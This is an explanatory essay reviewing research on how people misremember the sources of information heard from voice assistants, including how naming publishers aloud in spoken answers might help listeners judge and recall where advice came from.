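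The measure did not correct for guessing, so listeners could have scored lower on self-supplied words because they tended to guess "perceived". That tendency should also have raised their scores for presented words, but those scores did not differ significantly between listening and reading. Guessing is therefore unlikely to fully explain the lower scores for self-supplied words.

When listeners make this kind of mistake with an assistant, they are most likely to credit it with their own conclusions. Someone who hears that cooked rice keeps for a day may assume the same of pasta, and later remember the assistant saying so. If the answer had begun with "According to the Food Standards Agency", the listener might credit the agency with the advice about pasta too. Listeners can also make the opposite mistake and take the assistant's answer for their own knowledge.

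People identified the source of words more accurately when they said the pairs aloud than when they thought them, even though they said both the words presented to them and the words they supplied themselves. The researchers suggest that planning to say a word one has just thought of differs from planning to repeat one just heard, and leaves a more useful memory trace.

A much larger experiment found the opposite pattern of errors. In *Correlates of Hallucinatory Experiences in the General Population* (2021), Moseley, Aleman and colleagues tested 1,375 people in laboratories and online. Participants saw 48 words one at a time, and for each word they either heard a man's voice say it or were told to imagine hearing it. They then saw the same words again, mixed with 24 new ones. On average, they mistook 6.26 heard words for imagined ones and 4.04 imagined words for heard ones (d = 0.49).

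Garrison and colleagues found that people were more likely to mistake an imagined word for a perceived one than the reverse. Part of the disagreement may arise because they calculated confusions about the origin as a share of all errors, including old words that people called new. People recognised more of the words they had supplied themselves, so they called fewer of those words new, and confusions made up a larger share of the remaining errors.

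Suppose, for example, that people confuse the source of four presented words and four self-supplied words, and also mistake eight presented words and four self-supplied words for new ones. Confusions then make up 4 of 12 errors on presented words (33%) and 4 of 8 errors on self-supplied words (50%), although the number of confusions is the same for both. Moseley and colleagues counted the confusions rather than calculating their share of errors.

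The tasks differed too, since finishing "Laurel and…" takes more thought than imagining the sound of a word on the screen. It is unclear which error is more common among listeners. The larger experiment also can't show whether listening is worse than reading, because every word appeared in print whether or not a voice spoke it.

### A second later, and ten minutes later

People can lose track of a source almost at once. In *Is Source Information Automatically Available in Working Memory?*, Chen, Carlson and Wyble (2018) had people repeatedly judge whether a colour word matched the colour of a square. When unexpectedly asked for the square's colour, people often chose the colour the word had named. They remembered which colours had appeared but not which one had been a word.

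Delooze, Guitard and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with groups of 20 in *Rapid source forgetting across modalities* and found the same confusion when the question was about the word. They contrast this with an earlier experiment in which people heard the words and did not forget the source so quickly. They suggest this may be because of a long-established finding that people remember the latest items on a list better after hearing them than after reading them.

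This result favours speech, but it covers only a very short time, and "source" here means the form in which the information arrived. A listener may remember hearing "one day" without knowing that it came from the Food Standards Agency.

After a longer delay, listening can have a disadvantage. Kafkas, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Pupil response patterns distinguish true from false memories*, used lists of related words designed to produce false memories. One list included "thread", "pin" and "sewing" but not "needle", the word they all suggest. Forty people read 16 such lists aloud, and another 40 heard them. Ten minutes later, participants judged whether each word in a test was new, merely familiar, or one they could recollect with some detail of when they met it.

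Listeners claimed to recollect missing words about as often as words they had heard, whereas readers recollected the real words more often than the missing ones. Poorer overall memory among listeners doesn't explain this, because the gap between correct recognitions and false alarms was larger for listeners (37 percentage points) than for readers (28).

The groups aren't strictly comparable, because they took part in separate experiments and the readers heard their own voices as they read. But Kafkas and colleagues cite several earlier studies that also found fewer false memories after reading than after listening. One explanation is that reading leaves a visual memory that listening doesn't, so readers can reject "needle" because they don't remember how it looked.

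A false memory of this kind is also a mistake about the source, because the person credits the list with a word it did not contain. Similarly, someone who hears an assistant give several rules about leftovers might later remember another rule that fits well with them and believe the assistant said it.

The sound of a voice can affect how much people remember of what they hear. Snoddy, Silliman and colleagues (2019), in *It's Alive! Animate Sources Produce Mnemonic Benefits*, played word lists to 51 students, who recalled 28.8% of the words spoken in a human voice and 20.3% of those spoken in a computer's voice. Telling other students that a computer's voice was human did not produce the same benefit, so the sound seems to matter more than whether listeners believe the voice is human.

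The students had to recall words, not who had said them. But in the multinomial model, people can remember the source of an item only if they recognise the item, so a voice that makes claims harder to remember also means people remember fewer sources. The computer's voice came from the accessibility software on an Apple laptop. Assistants now sound much more human, so their disadvantage may be smaller.

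### Hearing two accounts of the same event

Research on earwitnesses, people who heard a crime or a conversation about one, uses material closer to ordinary life than word lists. In *Timing of testing affects earwitness memory*, Torrance and Thomas (2024) had people listen twice to a six-minute conversation in which a man described a robbery he had committed. Participants later heard a woman read a 90-second news report that changed some of the details. For example, the robber's Nixon mask might become a Clinton mask, and the $30,000 he stole might become $10,000.

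Participants then answered questions about the conversation. Next, they saw each of their answers and said whether they remembered it from the conversation, the report, both or neither. Some had also answered the same questions before they heard the report. The table shows the results for answers that gave one of the report's wrong details.

| Experiment | Group | Wrong details credited only to the conversation |
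|---|---|---|
| 1 (158 people), all in one session | No early test | 5 of 50 |
| | Heard the conversation a third time | 4 of 51 |
| | Early test | 0 of 74 |
| 2 (129 people), a day between conversation and report | No early test | 12 of 91 |
| | Early test | 4 of 122 |
| 3 (143 people), early test for everyone | A day between conversation and report | 4 of 119 |
| | Both in one session, final test a day later | 19 of 69 |

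The last two rows show the largest difference. When people heard both accounts in one session and took the final test the next day, they credited 28% of the wrong details to the conversation alone. When a day separated the two accounts, the figure was only 3%. A possible reason, under the framework, is that two recordings heard close together share more of their context and so have fewer features that distinguish them.

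The experiment can't fully separate this from ordinary forgetting. People who heard the accounts a day apart took the final test soon after the news report, while the others had a day to forget who had said what. Torrance and Thomas acknowledge that people may forget features of a source faster than details of an event.

The percentages also make the problem look more common than it was. The group that heard everything in one session gave fewer wrong details to begin with. The report could mislead each person on four questions, so the 19 mistakes came from 296 opportunities (about 6%). The other group made 4 mistakes in 276 opportunities (about 1%).

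Participants could usually identify the source when asked. In the first experiment, they correctly credited 130 of 175 wrong details to the news report, although they had just given those details as answers about the conversation. They had enough information to work out the source but had not used it. Outside a laboratory, someone who repeats an assistant's answer may never be asked where it came from.

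In the first two experiments, people who took the early test gave more of the report's wrong details on the final test, but they were also better at saying where those details came from. The researchers suggest that the early test's questions made people learn both the report and its source more thoroughly.

Everyone in these experiments listened, so the results don't show whether readers would have done better. An earlier study that Torrance and Thomas cite found that people who only heard a conversation remembered it less well four days later than people who also saw it. That study compared listening with and without pictures, and readers of plain text don't have pictures either.

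A listener who asks an assistant the same question twice could face a harder version of this task. The two recordings differed in style and in whether men or a woman did most of the talking. If an assistant gave the British limit for rice in one answer and the American limit in the next, it would use the same voice and manner for both.

### Remembering the brand behind the news

The Reuters Institute's *The Future of Voice and the Implications for News* includes a September 2018 survey of British and American adults. Among people who listened to a daily news update on a smart speaker, 23% in the UK and 7% in the US could not remember which news brand had produced it. In earlier studies of people who found news through search engines and social media, more than half could not recall the brand.

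The survey's charts of news brands are based on small samples of 109 people in the UK and 177 in the US. If the recall figures come from the same people, about 25 British and 12 American listeners could not name the brand, and the recall figures have margins of error of roughly 8 percentage points in the UK and 4 in the US.

The survey probably overstates how many people remembered the source. It relied on unverified self-reports, and listeners chose brands from a list, which is easier than recalling a name unaided. The BBC was the default news provider in the UK on Amazon's, Google's and Apple's speakers, and accounted for 64% of news update use. A British listener who didn't remember the brand could choose the BBC and usually be right, as in the worked example, where guesses that favour one source produce a high score.

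American listeners may have done better because more of them had changed their news provider or added another, and people are likely to remember a brand they picked themselves. The survey did not test this explanation.

The Reuters Institute suggests that listeners may have done better than people in the earlier studies because of strong branding within the audio. Repetition could also explain the difference, since someone who plays the same bulletin every morning has many chances to learn who makes it, while someone who follows a link from social media may see the site once. So the comparison does not show that people remember a source better when they hear it.

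A branded bulletin also differs from an answer that an assistant composes. The publisher usually makes the bulletin, and its presenters, style and jingles help listeners identify it. People use cues like these to work out where a memory came from. One publisher is responsible for everything in the bulletin, so a listener who remembers the brand knows the source of every item.

An assistant's own answer has none of these cues unless the assistant names the publisher, and the answer may combine claims from several publishers. When the 2018 survey took place, Google and Amazon already answered most spoken questions themselves instead of passing them to a news organisation. In the 2019 audit, Alexa named a source in about 29% of its answers. Listeners heard no source for the rest, so any publisher they mentioned later would have been a guess. More than 23% of listeners would probably fail to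 name the source of such an answer.

News updates have since become more like composed answers. In 2018, publishers expected at least one big platform to introduce a service that assembled bulletins from several news organisations, and they worried about getting credit for their stories. Alexa+ now draws on articles from many partners for its briefings. Unless Alexa names the newspapers, someone could listen to these briefings every morning, know that they came from Alexa, and never learn which newspaper had reported which story.

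## Whether people take an assistant's answer for their own knowledge

Someone who hears from an assistant that cooked rice keeps for a day may later forget both the assistant and the publisher, and believe they always knew it. Similarly, people who look up answers on Google tend to rate their own memory more highly afterwards. Two experiments with digital agents found no such increase. This evidence is indirect because none of these experiments tested what people remember about a publisher that an assistant named aloud.

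### What people think they know after a search

The main evidence is Ward's *People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own* (2021), which reports eight experiments with 1,917 people. In the first, participants answered 10 general knowledge questions, either unaided or with Google. They then filled in a questionnaire on cognitive self-esteem, a person's opinion of their own ability to think, remember and find information. Its statements include "I am smart" and "I have a better memory than most people" (quoted in Reynolds, *We mistake information we've googled for our own knowledge*, 2021). People who had used Google were more confident in their ability to find information, which is reasonable, but they were also more confident in their memory, even though Google had supplied the answers.

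Doing well on a test may simply make people feel good about themselves, so Ward also asked for predictions that could turn out wrong. Participants learned that they would take a second test without outside help, and those who had used Google on the first test expected to get more questions right than the others did. In another experiment, participants took the second test, and the Google users did no better than anyone else, according to *People attribute information they found online to their own memory* (Sanchez, 2022).

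Ward's *One with the Cloud* (2013), the doctoral dissertation that introduced the questionnaire, reports a pilot study with 66 people. Google users rated their memory at 3.67 out of 5, compared with 2.95 for people who worked unaided, and their thinking at 4.08, compared with 3.66. The averages for the whole questionnaire were 3.90 and 3.35, an effect size (d) of about 0.75 if the two groups were the same size.

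That is probably too high. In a larger experiment in the dissertation, with 511 people, the instructions about Google accounted for about 4% of the variation in scores, compared with 12% in the pilot. This experiment also included people who received no instructions about Google. Their scores did not differ significantly from those of people who had to work without it, which suggests that using Google raised people's opinion of themselves rather than the ban lowering it.

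Akgun and Toker (2025) found the same effect in *Modeling Changes in Individuals’ Cognitive Self-Esteem*. The 164 students they tested scored higher on the questionnaire with access to search tools than without it. Those who had scored lowest at first changed the most, but chance could explain part of that, because people with unusually low scores tend to score closer to the average the next time.

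The most direct tests asked people where particular answers had come from. For the dissertation, 68 people answered 30 trivia questions unaided and 30 with a search engine, either Google or the little-used Lycos. About five minutes later, they saw the same questions mixed with 20 new ones. Google users were more likely than Lycos users to classify a question they had looked up as one they had not (p = .043). The dissertation did not correct for guessing. However, if Google users had just guessed "myself" more often, they would probably also have been less likely to classify a question they had not looked up as one they had, and they did not make significantly fewer of those mistakes.

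In the 2021 version of this test, Ward compared Google with Wikipedia. Google users again mistook more of the online answers for their own knowledge. "People even forget that they Googled a question," Ward says in Texas McCombs' *We're Not as Smart as Google Makes Us Think We Are*. The Wikipedia pages surrounded each answer with other information, which may have helped people remember finding the answer online. A short spoken answer lacks this context, so listeners might make the same mistake at least as often as Google users.

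### Slowing the search down

Ward also looked for conditions that would weaken the effect. The table combines the results that Sanchez, Reynolds and Texas McCombs describe.

| Condition | Compared with | Opinion of own knowledge and memory | Predicted score on an unaided test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, medium questions | No Google | Higher | Higher |
| Google, easy questions | No Google | No difference | No difference |
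| Google, hard questions | No Google | No difference | Higher |
| Google, with results delayed by 25 seconds | No Google | No difference | No difference |
| Writing down an answer, then using Google | Google as usual | Lower | Lower |

Ward's explanation is that people often look up things they feel they know but can't quite recall, and Google answers before they can find out whether they would have remembered. The answer then looks familiar, and they conclude that they knew it all along. A delay of 25 seconds gives people time to search their memory and fail, and writing down an answer first makes the failure obvious. The results for question difficulty fit this explanation fairly well, because people can usually tell whether they know the answer to an easy or a hard question.

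Another experiment suggests that a feeling of success is enough to raise people's opinion of themselves. Some participants worked without Google, and Ward then falsely told them that they had answered 8 of the 10 questions correctly. Those who believed this were as confident in their memory as the Google users. This comparison is weaker than the others because Ward assigned the false scores at random, but participants decided whether to believe them, and those who did may have been more confident to begin with.

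Speed also matters in a more realistic setting. Google often displays a short answer, called a Featured Snippet, above its search results. In *Search Fluency Mistaken for Understanding*, Hamilton and Qi found that people who saw these snippets immediately were more confident in their own knowledge than people who saw them after a delay or not at all. Their confidence rose even on topics they had not looked up.

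Like the snippet, a voice assistant gives one answer without a list of results, but the listener has to wait while it speaks. A nine-word answer about rice takes only a few seconds, much less than Ward's delay, though perhaps long enough for some people to notice that they didn't know the answer.

### Asking a digital agent

Hamilton, Ward and Yao (2025), in *Mind or Machine?*, tested whether the effect persists when people get information from a conversational agent. In the first experiment, using a digital agent, unlike using a search engine, did not raise people's cognitive self-esteem. In the second, people who used a humanised agent seem to have rated themselves lower than people who used a less humanlike agent or answered by thinking alone, though the researchers write only that a humanised agent "may" have this effect. They conclude that conversation with an agent seems to help people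 distinguish what they know from what they have looked up.

The abstract of *Mind or Machine?* does not specify whether the agents spoke or typed, which matters a good deal here, and it does not include sample sizes or effect sizes. The reference list suggests an interest in speech, since it includes papers on Siri and Google's voice search and a book called *Wired for Speech*. But it also includes IBM's Watson Assistant, which companies use to build text chatbots. The experiments are therefore evidence about conversational agents, but not necessarily about spoken ones.

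The first result is also hard to weigh without the sample sizes, because a small experiment could easily miss an effect as modest as Google's was among the 511 people in Ward's dissertation. The second result is more informative if it holds up, because a fall in self-esteem can't be an undetected small rise.

Hamilton and colleagues posted their data in November 2023, so their participants did not use the voice assistants of 2026, which answer faster and sound more human. If Ward is right, faster answers should make people more likely to take credit for them, but the results for the humanised agent suggest that a more human manner should make people less likely to.

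### Why a separate speaker might help

When people want a fact from a friend, they have to find the friend, ask, and wait for a reply. Ward argues in the dissertation that these steps make it obvious that the knowledge belongs to someone else. Google gives few such signs. An assistant restores some of them, because the user has to address it, often by name, and it replies in a voice that is not the user's own.

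The source monitoring framework also suggests that people should attribute a spoken answer to the assistant rather than to themselves, because they hear another voice and remember asking a question. Experiments on heard and imagined words are inconclusive, since Garrison and colleagues and Moseley and colleagues found opposite patterns of error.

People seem to react to a voice assistant as though someone else were present. One essay in Pricer's (2022) dissertation, *Two Essays Examining the Effects of AIVA Search*, found that people who had searched with a voice assistant felt more embarrassed about products such as condoms and anti-gas medicine than those who had searched on a screen, even if they had only asked about the weather. Pricer attributes this to social presence.

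*Mind or Machine?* does not show that its agents helped people remember where their information came from. Cognitive self-esteem measures what people think of their abilities, and it could also fall because talking to a humanlike agent that knows all the answers makes them feel less clever. This would explain why people rated themselves lower after using the humanised agent than after thinking alone. If the agent had only clarified the boundary between people's own knowledge and its answers, one would expect the two groups to give themselves similar ratings.

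In the other half of Pricer's dissertation, people felt less in control of a search by voice assistant than of one on a screen, and afterwards they did worse on unrelated verbal and numerical tasks. This happened with both real and simulated assistants. If using an assistant makes people think less well for a while, those who then rate their own thinking lower could be right. Pricer did not test whether people took the assistant's answers for their own knowledge.

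Familiarity could also weaken any benefit of a separate speaker. Ward's comparison of Google with Lycos suggests that people stop noticing a tool they use constantly. Someone who has asked the same assistant about cooking every evening for three years may notice it no more than they notice Google.

### Forgetting the assistant and forgetting the publisher

Hamilton and colleagues' results suggest that people who use a conversational agent are less likely to mistake its knowledge for their own, at least for agents in general. This counts against the idea that sound makes every kind of source harder to identify. A single voice may help listeners separate the assistant's words from their own thoughts, even though it makes one publisher sound like another.

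"I knew that" and "a reliable publisher said that" are therefore separate mistakes, and people can make either without the other. Suppose the assistant attributes its advice on rice to Chowhound, the food website. A week later, the person in Leeds might believe any of these:

| What the listener believes | The assistant's part | The publisher |
|---|---|---|
| "I've always known that" | Forgotten | Forgotten |
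| "The assistant told me" | Remembered | Forgotten |
| "The assistant told me, and it was Food Standards Agency advice" | Remembered | Wrong |
| "I read it on Chowhound" | Forgotten | Remembered |

The first mistake makes people overconfident in themselves, so they may not check the answer or look it up again before acting on it. A measure of cognitive self-esteem would not detect the third mistake, because someone can judge their own memory realistically and still credit the wrong publisher. A test in which people chose between two publishers would miss everyone who thought they had already known the answer.

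### Mixing one's own work with a chatbot's

*The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study of the first kind of mistake, in writing. Its 184 participants produced five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the ocean, and then wrote a sentence about each idea. At each stage, they had a chatbot beside the text editor for half the problems, so they wrote some sentences with AI about their own ideas, and others without AI about ideas they had produced with it. A week later, they saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 unfamiliar ones, and had to decide which they had worked on and whether they had used AI for the idea and for the sentence.

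People remembered the source of an idea best when they had come up with the idea and written the sentence themselves. Compared with that, the odds of a correct answer were 95% lower when the idea came from the chatbot and they wrote the sentence, and 86% lower when the idea was their own and the chatbot wrote the sentence. When the chatbot supplied both, they did better than in these mixed cases but worse than when they had worked alone.

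These differences look larger as odds than as percentages. Suppose people were right about 90% of the ideas when they had worked alone, which is odds of 9 to 1. Reducing those odds by 95% would leave 0.45 to 1, or 31% correct. Reducing them by 86% would leave 1.26 to 1, or 56% correct.

People sometimes credited themselves with the chatbot's ideas and sometimes credited the chatbot with their own. One explanation is that they remembered how they had produced one part and assumed that the other part had the same source. They also overestimated their accuracy by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

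The experiment was entirely in writing, so it does not test speech. It also involved joint work, whereas someone who asks about rice contributes nothing to the answer. Telling a flatmate in one's own words that rice keeps for a day is closer to the experiment, because it resembles writing a sentence about a chatbot's idea, the condition in which people were worst at remembering whose idea it was. A listener who remembers that evening that the advice came from the assistant might therefore forget the source after repeating the advice a few times, though nobody has tested this.

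### Facts on a page nobody was trying to remember

In *Who—or What—Told You?*, Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to the second kind of mistake. They tested whether people spontaneously sort what they read into AI-written and human-written content. The University of Mannheim researchers told 101 German speakers to imagine preparing for a pub quiz. Participants read 84 trivia statements, each on a simplified screenshot of one of six websites. Three sites had AI-written content, like ChatGPT, and three had human-written content, like Wikipedia.

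Participants did not know that a memory test would follow. In the test, they saw the 84 statements along with 42 new ones, and either chose the website each had come from or marked it as new. Their wrong answers show whether they grouped the sources by type. Someone who forgets that a statement came from ChatGPT but remembers that it came from an AI should pick another AI site, such as Gemini, more often than Wikipedia. The researchers used a multinomial model, like the one for remembering speakers, to separate this kind of memory from guessing.

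| Estimated probability | AI-written sites | Human-written sites |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering the website | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Remembering only whether AI or people wrote it | 0.00 | 0.12 |

Participants remembered the statements well, with a 0.79 probability of recognising an old one or detecting a new one, but they remembered almost nothing about where the statements came from. Metzger and colleagues point out that this limits what they can conclude about AI, because participants may have ignored the websites altogether. The difference between AI and human writers may matter to people once they notice who the writer is. The researchers plan a follow-up with more prominent sources.

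The experiment used only written statements, so it can't show whether a voice would have helped or hurt people's memory for the source. But it shows that people can have a source in front of them and remember almost nothing about it. Symeonidou and Kuhlmann's students did much better, even with two similar speakers, but they were trying to remember who said what. People who ask an assistant about rice are more like the Mannheim participants, since they want the answer and don't expect a test on who published it.

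## Naming the source aloud

Listeners can't judge the reliability of a publisher they never hear named, or remember it later. Naming the publisher aloud adds a few seconds to each answer, but few experiments have tested whether it helps. Gaiser and Utz compared spoken answers that named a good source, a weak one or none. In *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (2020), González, Bansal and colleagues tested spoken answers with evidence from a named Wikipedia article. Most other research on the effects of citing sources concerns citations on a screen, so applying it to speech is an inference.

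### Five versions of the rice answer

The times below assume that the assistant speaks 150 words a minute, or 0.4 seconds a word, so that eight words take 3.2 seconds.

| Version | Wording | Words | Time | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No source | "Cooked rice keeps for one day in the fridge." | 9 | 3.6 s | None |
| Source first | "According to the Food Standards Agency, cooked rice keeps for one day in the fridge." | 15 | 6.0 s | 2.4 s |
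| Source last | "Cooked rice keeps for one day in the fridge, according to the Food Standards Agency." | 15 | 6.0 s | 2.4 s |
| A source for each claim | "According to the Food Standards Agency, cooked rice keeps for one day in the fridge. The agency also warns that bacterial spores can survive cooking." | 25 | 10.0 s | 6.4 s |
| Sources that disagree | "The Food Standards Agency advises eating refrigerated rice within one day, but the US Department of Agriculture allows three to four days for leftovers." | 24 | 9.6 s | 6.0 s |

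Without a source, the listener can judge the figure only by how plausible it sounds and how far they trust the assistant. If the assistant names the agency, before or after the claim, the listener can also consider whether a food regulator is likely to know the answer and whether its advice applies where they live.

When the assistant gives a source for each claim, the listener learns that the agency gave the reason as well as the limit. Of the 16 extra words, 11 are attribution and 5 are the new claim, so attribution adds 4.4 of the extra 6.4 seconds.

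Only the last version reveals that two official bodies disagree. The words "for leftovers" add 0.8 seconds but are worth including, because they show that the American limit is not specific to rice. The answer doesn't explain the disagreement, so a cautious listener can choose the shorter limit but can't tell whether the longer one is safe.

An assistant usually can't name its sources just by reading a chatbot's answer aloud. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) examined product recommendations from five AI systems and found that between 92.1% (Grok) and 99.9% (GPT-5.2) of the answers had no web address or bracketed citation in their text. Systems that cited sources kept them in a separate data field, as OpenAI's search does. Even that field may not be enough, because an assistant may have an address without knowing what kind of source it belongs to. The paper classified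 61% of Perplexity's source records and 38% of Grok's as "other" or unattributable.

### Hearing the evidence as well as the name

González and colleagues asked people to accept or reject answers from a question-answering system. They hired 75 online workers for each of seven conditions and gave each worker 40 questions, chosen so that the system was right half the time. Workers earned 15 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one.

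Some workers heard only the answer, and others also heard the system's confidence level. The rest heard the answer, the confidence level and some evidence, which the voice introduced with "I found the following evidence in a wikipedia passage titled" and the name of the article. The table shows how often people made the correct decision, compared with 50% for guessing.

| What people received | Heard | Read |
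|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.2% | Not tested |
| Answer and confidence | 68.1% | Not tested |
| Answer, confidence and one sentence of evidence | 75.6% | 74.7% |
| Answer, confidence and a condensed summary | 71.3% | Not tested |
| Answer, confidence and a full passage | 70.4% | 77.6% |

One sentence of evidence helped listeners more than a full passage. Answers with one sentence took about 15 seconds to play, and those with a passage took 30 to 40. Nearly 65% of the people who heard the passages thought they were too long, while more than 85% of those who read the same passages thought they were the right length. The condensed summary was as short as the single sentence and contained more information, but it showed no statistically significant improvement over the confidence level alone.

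The sentence of evidence also helped listeners tell right answers from wrong ones. Those who heard it accepted 34% of the wrong answers, compared with 40% for those who heard only the confidence level. Given these figures and the overall scores, they must also have accepted roughly 85% of the right answers, compared with about 76% for the other group. The gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers was therefore about 51 percentage points with the evidence and about 36 without it.

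The experiment can't show how much the name contributed, because it always came with the evidence. Every source was also a Wikipedia article, so the publisher's name couldn't help anyone tell a good answer from a bad one. Most of the benefit probably came from the sentence of evidence, which an attribution such as "according to the Food Standards Agency" doesn't include. The researchers had also removed questions where the system was right but its evidence didn't show why, so the evidence may have looked more useful than it would in ordinary use.

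Evidence that merely sounded relevant misled people. When asked for the patron saint of adoptive parents, the system named Saint Anthony of Padua and quoted a sentence about his birth, his other name and his religious order. None of this concerned adoption, yet many people accepted the answer. Cases like this made up 60 to 65% of the errors in the conditions with evidence.

### Before or after the claim, quoted or paraphrased

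Naming the source first lets listeners weigh a claim as they hear it. Naming it last gives them the answer sooner, which suits someone in a hurry, but they may interrupt or stop listening before they hear the source. After a long answer, they also have to work out how much of it the attribution covers.

The best evidence on how wording affects memory for sources comes from studies of reading. In *The Influence of Direct and Indirect Speech on Source Memory*, Eerland and Zwaan (2018) had people read a story about four colleagues in a pub. Some read the colleagues' remarks as direct speech (Jane said, "Let's go home"), and others read them as indirect speech (Jane suggested going home). Everyone then answered 24 questions about which colleague had said what.

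| Experiment | People | Correct speaker, indirect speech | Correct speaker, direct speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 272 | 61% | 54% |
| 2 | 228 | 58% | 52% |
| 3 | 218 | 62% | 52% |
| 4 | 140 | 53% | 46% |

In every experiment, people remembered who had made a remark better when it was reported in indirect speech, although the differences in the first two experiments could be due to chance when taken separately. Assuming people guessed evenly among the four colleagues whenever they had forgotten, they remembered the speaker of about 49% of the indirect remarks in the third experiment and 36% of the direct ones. The fourth experiment also tested memory for the remarks themselves, and the two groups did equally well (85%).

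Eerland and Zwaan suggest that a direct quotation moves the reader from the narrator's point of view to the speaker's, and that this shift weakens the link between the speaker's name and the words. If the same happens in speech, a paraphrase such as "The Food Standards Agency advises eating rice within a day" should help people remember the source better than a direct quotation from the agency's page. But the participants were readers, and the sources were characters in a story. Nobody has repeated the experiment with publishers and an assistant's voice.

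The first experiment also compared direct quotations that named the speaker before the quote with ones that named the speaker after it. Readers identified 54% of the speakers either way, so the result gives no reason to choose one position for the sake of memory. However, the researchers didn't vary the position of the name in indirect speech, which is closer to how assistants usually talk.

Another drawback of quotation in speech is that listeners can't tell where the publisher's words stop unless the voice says "quote" and "end quote" or changes noticeably. Any part of the system that paraphrases lines before speaking them, as OpenAI trained GPT-Live to do, could also turn an accurate quotation into a false one. Quotation makes most sense when the exact wording matters, as in a legal definition or the instructions on a medicine.

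### Publisher, document and date

The publisher's name helps a listener decide whether to believe a claim, and the document's name helps them find where it was made. A British listener can judge reliability better from "the Food Standards Agency" than from "the Home food fact checker", but the agency publishes many pages. Giving both names adds four words, or 1.6 seconds. The publisher's name is probably enough for a simple answer, as long as the assistant can supply the document when asked.

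Some names need explaining. "According to Britain's Food Standards Agency" has as many words as "According to the Food Standards Agency" and gives a listener abroad a reason to check local advice. A web address can be harder to interpret. Alexa has wrongly credited false claims to fact-checkers, and one such answer began "From aap.com.au", which would mean little to someone who didn't recognise the Australian Associated Press's website.

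A short description may help people judge a source more than it helps them remember it. In their third experiment, Eerland and Zwaan gave readers each colleague's age, home state and appearance before the story. The advantage of indirect speech became clearer, but these readers identified about as many speakers as those in the first experiment, who got no descriptions.

A date is most useful when the answer can go out of date. "On a page updated in July 2025" adds seven words, or 2.8 seconds if "2025" counts as one word, and "as of July 2025" adds four. A date is worth including for news, prices or a company's plans. It is less useful for the rice answer, because the bacteria behave much as they did last year and only the official advice is likely to change. An update date can also mislead, since an agency may update a page to fix a spelling mistake without reviewing the advice.

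### Marking the assistant's own conclusions

Suppose someone asks on Wednesday whether they can eat rice they cooked on Monday. An assistant could answer, "According to the Food Standards Agency, Monday's rice is too old." But the agency has only published a general limit. The assistant applied that limit to this rice and attributed its own conclusion to the agency.

A clearer answer would be: "The Food Standards Agency advises eating refrigerated rice within one day. By that limit, Monday's rice is too old." The words "By that limit" take 1.2 seconds to say and separate the agency's advice from the assistant's reasoning. This matters more when the reasoning is doubtful. If the assistant extends the advice about rice to another food, the listener needs to know that the agency's advice doesn't cover that food.

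An answer that comes entirely from the model's training has no page to name. The assistant could say "This isn't from a source I looked up", which takes 3.2 seconds. Saying nothing about the source is quicker, but listeners in Gaiser and Utz's study didn't treat a missing source as a warning.

### Answers from several sources

People may object to the length of an answer that combines sources. Versteeg and Hauff (2020), at Delft University of Technology, compared three voice assistants in *Presenting Web Search Results over a Speech-Only Channel with Minimal Cognitive Load*. One gave a single answer from one source, another used one source in a question-and-answer format, and the third combined several sources. The researchers recruited 40 people and analysed the results of 21, after excluding those who had unsuitable equipment, didn't follow the instructions, or had incomplete results.

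Participants asked all three assistants about the Hubble telescope or tunnel disasters and rated each one on a slider. They did this four times, twice with answers the researchers had written in advance and twice with answers from a live web search. In one round of each kind, they also had to click a red dot whenever it appeared on the screen, so the researchers could measure how much attention the assistant demanded.

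The average ratings out of 100 were 53.2 for the single answer, 49.1 for the question-and-answer format and 39.4 for several sources, which did significantly worse (p = .006). But the answers with several sources averaged 1,091 characters, compared with 218 for the single answers, and often took most of a minute to play. The experiment therefore can't separate a dislike of several sources from a dislike of long answers. The dot game showed no significant difference in attention.

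The paper includes everyone's ratings, which allow a further comparison.

| Answers | One source | One source, question and answer | Several sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written in advance | 66.8 | 65.2 | 50.9 |
| From a live web search | 39.5 | 33.0 | 28.0 |

Switching from prepared answers to a live search lowered the ratings by 23 to 32 points, more than the 11 to 16 point gap between answers that used one source and answers that used several. People seem to have cared more about whether the assistant gave a good answer than about how many sources it used.

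Versteeg and Hauff do not mention whether the voices named their sources, so the study is evidence more about combining sources than about attribution. It also gives little reason to avoid the rice answer with two sources that disagree, because that answer has about 150 characters, fewer than the average single-source answer in the experiment. The researchers noticed that people seemed to dislike even the shorter answers with several sources, but they had only five cases and drew no conclusion.

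### The assistant as messenger

Attribution also changes the assistant's apparent role. Without a source, the assistant seems to be giving its own advice, but when it says "According to the Food Standards Agency", it acts as a messenger, much like a newsreader.

Cho and Sundar tested this distinction with advertisements in *Should Siri be a Source or Medium for Ads?* (2022). They gave 264 people scenarios in which Siri either advertised something itself or delivered an advertisement by a human spokesperson. People who used assistants mainly for information felt less in control when Siri was the source, and this made them resist the message. People who used assistants for company felt more social presence and found the interaction more pleasant when Siri was the source.

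Someone asking about rice probably wants information, so these results slightly favour presenting the assistant as a messenger. But people may resist advertisements for reasons that don't apply to food safety advice. The study's main findings are also about how people felt about the interaction, and they don't show whether people would believe a fact more, or judge it better, if Siri credited it to someone else.

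### What citations do on a screen

Readers can open a citation on a screen, but most don't. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, He and Liu (2025) asked 394 Americans to research a controversial topic with a chatbot and write a short essay about it. One group saw no sources, and the others saw them in a collapsible list, cards that appeared when they pointed at a citation, a list below each answer, or a sidebar.

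On average, people with the list or the sidebar moved their pointers over the sources about 25 times, but people in every group with sources clicked on fewer than one. No design significantly changed how credible people found the chatbot, but those with the sidebar changed their agreement with the topic's claims more than those without sources did. He and Liu tested many outcomes, so some of the significant results may be due to chance. If the sidebar effect is real, it suggests that sources can persuade people who never open them.

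In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) found that information about sources could steer people towards better answers. They showed crowd workers two written answers to a question and asked which they trusted more, then asked again after adding an explanation to each. When the explanation was about sources, the better answer came with a list of supporting passages and the worse one with a notice that it had "no traceable origin". This moved 23 of 100 choices to the better answer.

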